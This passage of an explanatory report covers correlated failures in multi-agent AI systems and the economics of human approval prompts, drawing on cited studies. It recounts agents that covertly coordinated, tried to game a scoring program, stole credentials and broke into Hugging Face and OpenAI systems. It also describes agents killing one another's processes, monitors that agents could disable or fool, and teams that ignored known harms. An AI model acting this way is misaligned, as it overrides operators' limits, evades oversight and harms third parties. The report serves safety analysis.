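Suppose q is 1%. Independent agents would cause about ten accidents a day, and a day with 30 would come less than once in a million. Now suppose that on one day in a hundred something goes wrong with a component that all the agents use. On the other 99 days, about nine agents have accidents, and on the bad day about 109 do. The average is still ten a day and the correlation works out at 0.01. (Both q and ρ are invented for the example.)

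The bad day can do far more harm than ten or so ordinary days combined. If the company's engineers can repair 20 accidents a day, they can keep up with the usual nine. After the bad day they have 89 left over, and since new accidents leave them only 11 spare repairs a day, they need more than a week to catch up. Customers who share a hosting provider would also all ask it for help at once.

When failures cluster, there are also more days with few or no accidents than there would be if agents failed independently at the same average rate. Several quiet months are therefore weaker evidence that the risk is low.

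### What agents have in common

The most obvious component that agents share is the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents started building a game together, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop" without any instruction about names. In another trial, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but the system nearly stopped working because every agent chose the same tactic.

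Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run Claude. An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates the effect of similar choices from the effect of bad ones. Groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When each agent in a group saw a different random number in its prompt, the overall share of requests to A hardly changed (158 of 216, compared with 160 without the numbers). But the choices within each group were more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job.

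A shared permission checker could have a similar effect on accidents. Claude Code's checker is now the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so if it wrongly approves a kind of command, that kind of command could run at many companies on the same day. It doesn't always judge the same command the same way, so it might still block the command at some of them. A shared checker also lets its developer correct a weakness for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's tests.

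Default settings also spread risk, because a change in one release alters how thousands of agents behave, usually without their users deciding anything. Outside services that many agents depend on spread risk too. Before PocketOS lost its database, every Railway customer's agents could delete a storage volume immediately with one request. Railway's later fix protected all of those customers.

When an agent's credentials give it access to shared infrastructure, one error can also cause many losses. In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a shared cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic says its checker blocked the commands. Because the agent's account could reach everybody's work, a single miss by the checker would have been enough to cause widespread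 losses.

### How errors pass from one agent to another

Agents also affect one another directly. When one agent delegates a task to another, the task looks authorised to the agent receiving it, even if the user never asked for it. An agent given a legitimate task may also read a page containing planted instructions and bring the attacker's aims back with its results, which is why Anthropic checks the work that delegated agents return.

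Adding agents doesn't reliably add scrutiny. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

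### Nobody's job

Social psychologists call it "diffusion of responsibility" when people in a group leave a problem to someone else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same thing in agents. They compared a single agent with a team of eight programmers and a manager that divided up the work, all running the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

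Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did, but the gap varied widely. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap seemed to grow with capability on this task, but not on a second one, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one of them alone.

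To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often and tended to stay within their own module even after seeing a problem that a single agent would have dealt with. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams in the sepsis task, and adjusting for the three behaviours cut the gap to 4 points. This fits diffusion of responsibility, though a statistical adjustment can't prove it. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

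A group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. This raised the team's score by 32 points in the sepsis task.

The remedy is hard to reconcile with narrow permissions. Limiting each agent to its own module reduces the damage it can do, but also stops it from repairing faults elsewhere. The safety lead worked partly because it had broader authority than the other agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their tasks measured judgement between two stated goals, which is quite different from an error such as deleting the wrong database.

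### When each agent serves a different person

The agents in those teams had the same assignment, but colleagues who each run an agent on a shared cluster give their agents different assignments. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this arrangement in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In each scenario, several users wanted more of a shared resource than was available. Either one coordinating agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others.

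The table gives results for three of the four settings. For the computing budget and the merge queue, the percentages are shares of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
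| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

Part of the trouble with the computing budget was that many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at some point. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. Some agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, but that doesn't help the users whose jobs were stopped. A model classified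 whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers didn't check its classifications against human judgments.

In group bookings, the problem was often timing. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone's agent had sent the request to the booking agent, but the booking agent had seen it by the time it booked in only 47% to 67%. The researchers reran failed bookings with a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the rule. Giving one agent sole control of checkout barely helped, though a lead agent did help with the computing budget. In the clinic, giving every agent better instructions raised the score of Opus 5's team to 95%, above the coordinator's score.

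Sharing resources can also lead to open conflict between agents. In a test based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling one another's accounts and killing one another's programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Each agent was following its own user's instructions, so checking its first steps against that user's request might have revealed little wrong. The agents could lock one another out only because they had administrator rights on the shared machine.

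### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known failure involving many agents happened in July 2026, when agents in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Nearly all ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

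METR and OpenAI give the following sequence:

- **7–8 July:** OpenAI restarted the tests with tens of thousands of agents. Some of those stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for others through an internal service that they all used for installing software.
- **9 July:** One agent began assigning work to many others, most of it aimed at tricking the program that scored the tests.
- **10 July:** An agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them.
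- **11 July:** Agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds dropped other work to join in.
- **12 July:** Many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR doesn't know why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Over the next six days, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to the activity, and it made the connection to Hugging Face.

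OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and took credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused part of its training of new models.

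The formula for independent actions can't describe correlated failure on this scale. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part in the attack. Their behavior had several common causes, starting with the software service that let them communicate. Many also had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

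The agents also shared a false belief that led hundreds of them to attack another company, and none of them corrected it. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but thought the scoring program would reject answers obtained that way. Most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn more about how the scoring worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs and passed.

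The agents gave each other permission as well as information. One hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, but METR found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none did. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials, much like the programmers who left faults in other modules alone.

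METR's account has some weaknesses. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. They found the model unreliable and sometimes too lenient toward the agents, and it had also taken part in the attack. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details.

### Time to notice

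PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for anybody to intervene. The Hugging Face attack took days, and people still didn't stop it in time. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in early July didn't know what that meant.

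OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident, so the result probably makes them look better than they are. METR's June report found that monitoring systems in real use caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool some of them.

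The tests also ran without the permission reviewer and other protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's system prompt and harness could make the research model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Ordinary coding agents are therefore much less likely to behave this way, and the break-in can't be used to estimate p or ρ. It does show that hundreds of agents can join in one harmful action without a person directing them.

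The case for a similar failure in everyday coding work is more theoretical. The compounding formula and the elevenfold variance follow from assumed inputs, and the evidence on teams comes from experiments. The accidents at PocketOS and in the Gmail inbox each began with a single agent. A flaw in one popular checker or default setting could cause accidents at many companies on the same day, but this is an inference from how many people use them. Anthropic and OpenAI could test it by counting how often the same kind of miss appears in their records of unrelated customers' sessions within a few hours.

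## When should an agent have to stop and ask?

A company that runs many agents has to pick the actions that are worth an interruption. A short calculation gives a starting point.

### A rule for a single action

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action runs, h the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. A review cuts it to p(1 − h)L but costs c. Asking pays when the reduction is larger than the cost:

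phL > c

Assume that p, the chance that a command is dangerous, is 1 in 10,000, that a prompt costs $1 (a minute of someone's time at $60 an hour), and that a model's check costs one cent. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the permission-checking model stopped 89%. At those rates, a prompt is worth its cost only when the possible loss is above about $74,000, while the model's check is worth its cost above about $112.

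The last two columns give the smallest loss that justifies each check, for two values of p:

| Check | Cost | Catch rate | Harm in 1 of 10,000 actions | Harm in 1 of 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, as in Anthropic's experiment | $1 | 13.6% | $74,000 | $740 |
| Person, as in Yan's experiment | $1 | 59.6% | $17,000 | $170 |
| Permission checker | $0.01 | 89% | $112 | $1.12 |
| Person, after the checker has allowed the action | $1 | 0.6% | $1.8 million | $18,000 |

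The 0.6% in the last row comes from the six commands, out of 1,053, that testers refused and the checker allowed. Six refusals are too few for a precise figure, and a reviewer who knows something the checker doesn't could do far better.

The value of p depends on the request as well as the command. Deleting a folder is riskier after "tidy things up" than after an instruction that names the folder, so an agent may need to ask before running the same command in one session but not in another.

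The cost of asking varies too. A prompt that holds up an overnight job until morning might cost $200 instead of $1, which would raise the first threshold from $74,000 to almost $15 million. An agent working overnight does better to postpone the action and work on something else.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each prompt separately, but answering one prompt seems to make people less attentive to the next. Suppose an agent raises 50 routine prompts and then asks to change a live database, with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The database prompt would save $170 on average if it came first, at the testers' early catch rate of 17%, but only $50 if it came last, at their later rate of 5%. The routine prompts therefore cost $120 in lost protection, or $2.40 each. Some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, so $2.40 is probably too high, but each routine prompt still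 reduces protection as well as taking time.

Expected value can also understate the harm of extreme losses. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100, but losing $1 million would bankrupt a company with $200,000 in the bank, and it would barely notice losing $100. This is also why people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. A company could allow for this by counting any loss that would put it out of business as several times larger than it is, or by barring the agent from actions that risk such a loss, whatever their expected value.

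A person or model also has to estimate p and L before the action runs. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Given that guess, the rule might well have allowed it.

### Sorting actions into tiers

Nobody can work out these numbers for every tool call, so products sort actions into tiers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement called an approval gate, in which the harness blocks some actions outright, runs low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. An action's tier depends on how much damage it could do and whether it can be undone.

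The table below adds likelihood, and a model's check between running freely and asking a person. The chances and losses are invented.

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Can someone undo it? | Expected loss | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file tracked in Git | 1 in 1,000 | $5 | Yes, in minutes | $0.005 | Run |
| Install an unfamiliar outside package | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | Partly, by replacing stolen keys | $0.50 | Model checks |
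| Delete eleven branches from a shared server | 1 in 20 | $500 | Only if someone has a copy | $25 | Ask |
| Email a price quote to a customer | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | No | $20 | Ask |
| Delete a live database with no separate backup | 1 in 100 | $1 million | No | $10,000 | Block |

Reversibility lowers L, the cost of a mistake. Rewriting a lost file might take hours, but restoring the old version from Git takes about five minutes of work, or $5. With a loss that small, even a one-cent check would cost more than it saved.

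An automatic checker that catches 89% of harmful packages costs one cent per package and saves about 45 cents on average. Asking a person costs a dollar and would save only 50 cents on average even if the person caught every harmful package, so a prompt isn't worthwhile.

A prompt about the branches saves $3.40 on average, even at the testers' catch rate. A checker would be cheaper, but checkers did badly on vague requests like this one, and the user may be the only one who knows about a colleague's unfinished work. A prompt about the email is also justified, because it saves $2.72.

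For the database, an approval prompt would save $1,360 on average but leave an expected loss of $8,640. Unless the deletion is worth more than that to the company, the agent shouldn't be able to do it, even with approval. A person who wants the database deleted can do it themselves.

Huang and Zhou point out that the tiers can be too coarse or too fine. A single tier for all deletions would treat a scratch file like a customer database, while hundreds of narrow categories would be hard to maintain. When an agent does have to ask a person, Salerno and colleagues recommend that the request make clear whether anyone can reverse the action.

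### Low-risk code changes at Meta

Meta runs a tiered system for changes to its code, which colleagues would otherwise have to review. The number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of agents, and the share reviewed within 24 hours has been falling. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how the system, RADAR, typically handles a change written by an AI agent:

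1. Fixed rules send some changes to a person, including any that touch open-source code or code covered by US financial-reporting law.
2. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause trouble, mainly an incident in a live system. By default, only changes among the safest 20% go on. For agents following a set of instructions with a good safety record, the limit can be 50%.
3. A language model reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident in its verdict and find only safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests.
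4. The change joins the shared code after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, including some written by people, and added 331,720 of them to the shared code. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes outside RADAR, and engineers reversed them at one-third the rate.

RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause incidents, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, whoever reviewed them. RADAR is much more selective than that, and it excludes any set of agent instructions that has led to an incident in the past 60 days. The rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed,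 including more than 200,000 that it didn't itself add to the shared code.

A fair test would be to send human reviewers a random half of the changes that RADAR is ready to approve. Meta hasn't reported one. The closest evidence is a footnote, which seems to mean that experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

Even so, Meta's record supports skipping human review for these changes. When p is low enough, a prompt isn't worth the interruption, however good the reviewer is, and RADAR's results suggest that a company can identify a large group of such changes in advance. Adams and colleagues also report that safety stayed stable after Meta widened one of the limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Engineers can usually reverse a code change, so the result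 may not apply to tool calls in general, some of which, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### When in the task to ask

A person can also check several actions together. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied where in a task to put those checks. The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents, and these people mostly checked the work only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check.

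Checking more often shortens the search but takes time itself. If each step is correct with probability q, the chance that something has gone wrong after n steps is

1 − q^n

If an agent gets each step right 91% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 31% after four steps and 78% after 16. Zhou and colleagues' model uses this chance, along with the time needed to check a result, find an error and redo the work, to choose the checkpoints that keep total time lowest. In a 16-step image-editing task, it puts a check after nearly every step if accuracy per step is 70% or lower, and only at the end if accuracy is 99%.

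The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the participants preferred the checkpoints.

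The runs in that comparison contained planted errors, so the figures leave out the time that checkpoints waste when the agent does everything right. The model assumes that people spot every error at a checkpoint, but Anthropic's testers didn't. It also ignores any harm other than lost time. At 99% accuracy per step, about 15% of 16-step runs would contain an error. A final check is enough if the agent has cropped an image badly, but comes too late if it has emailed the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

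The best time for an agent to stop and ask depends on what can go wrong. Reviewing the plan can catch a misunderstood goal before the agent spends time on it, but not problems that the agent runs into later. In a long task, checkpoints limit how much work an early mistake can spoil. The agent needs to ask just before it takes an irreversible action. For changes that someone can still undo, a review at the end may be enough.

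### Learning from the user's answers

Developers differ in how often they want to hear from an agent. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred to be asked questions at key milestones, and two wanted questions only when something risky or unexpected came up.

The agent Hedwig learns each developer's preferences from past approvals and refusals. It first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on changing files in a particular folder. A statistical model then scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In a demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but were listed for the developer to inspect later, and those below 0.20 waited for the developer's answer.

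In a small test, the researchers trained Hedwig on 20 decisions by a fictional cautious developer and gave it two programming tasks with 11 changes to files. Another model judged that four of the changes needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about two. When the fictional developer was permissive, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

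The test used no real developers and ran each task only once. It also didn't account for Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which would have given the developer a chance to stop the changes the agent didn't ask about.

A more basic problem is that an approval doesn't always express a preference. Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that developers want fewer questions. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, many of them probably by reflex. A system that learns from their answers could treat inattention as trust and ask even less. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether a change can be undone, so it can't use that to ask less often about edits than about deletions.

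### When someone else pays for the mistake

Even a system that perfectly matches a user's preferences can be too lax for other people, who bear part of L. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, of which the user would bear $500 and colleagues or customers the rest. At the testers' catch rate, a prompt saves $13.60 on average, well above its $1 cost. But it saves the user only 68 cents, so the user is better off without it.

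In general, someone who bears a share s of the loss has a threshold 1/s times as high as the one that would be best for everyone together. In this example s is 5%, which raises the threshold from about $740 to about $14,700.

This can happen even when the user isn't selfish, because the saved minute is obvious and the harm to others is rare and uncertain. A programmer who deletes a colleague's branch will probably hear about it and so bear some of the loss. Strangers, such as the people the Kiro outage cut off, have less influence.

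Companies can have the same problem. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. The industry leaders, officials and other experts they consulted ranked better permission frameworks for agents third among AI security priorities. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its advice, including one that makes tools for monitoring agents.

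### Settings, legal duties and liability

An employer bears more of the loss than a single programmer does, so its best threshold is closer to the one that is best for everyone. It can enforce that threshold through administrator settings, such as disabling bypass mode. But the people who choose these settings may also bear only part of the loss. Meta lets each of its internal organisations set its own risk limits for RADAR. According to Adams and colleagues, one has relaxed the limit so far that the risk score hardly restricts changes written by bots, so stopping risky ones depends on the language model's review.

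Many users never open the settings, so the vendor's defaults determine when their agents stop and ask. Vendors have some reason to set careful defaults, since an accident at one customer can put off others. But they also sell speed, and users who find the default too slow can often loosen it or choose another product.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and the amount of oversight it requires depends on the system's risk and autonomy. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure, so most coding agents would fall outside Article 14. Most of these duties were originally due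 to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Liability makes whoever causes a loss pay for it, which gives them a reason to consider that loss when they choose a threshold. It fully corrects the threshold only if the expected payment equals the harm to others. If only one harmful incident in ten leads to a payment, each payment would have to be ten times the harm.

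California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

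California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the break-in.

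Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents as one violation, which is only a guess, the penalties would total about $3.5 million. The court orders and any surrender of profits could matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size.

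The suit concerns OpenAI's own tests, so it may do little to settle who pays when a customer turns off the prompts and an agent damages someone else's system. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give vendors a stronger reason to choose cautious defaults, but it could also make users less careful if they expected the developer to pay.

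Liability also depends on people finding out what happened. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.
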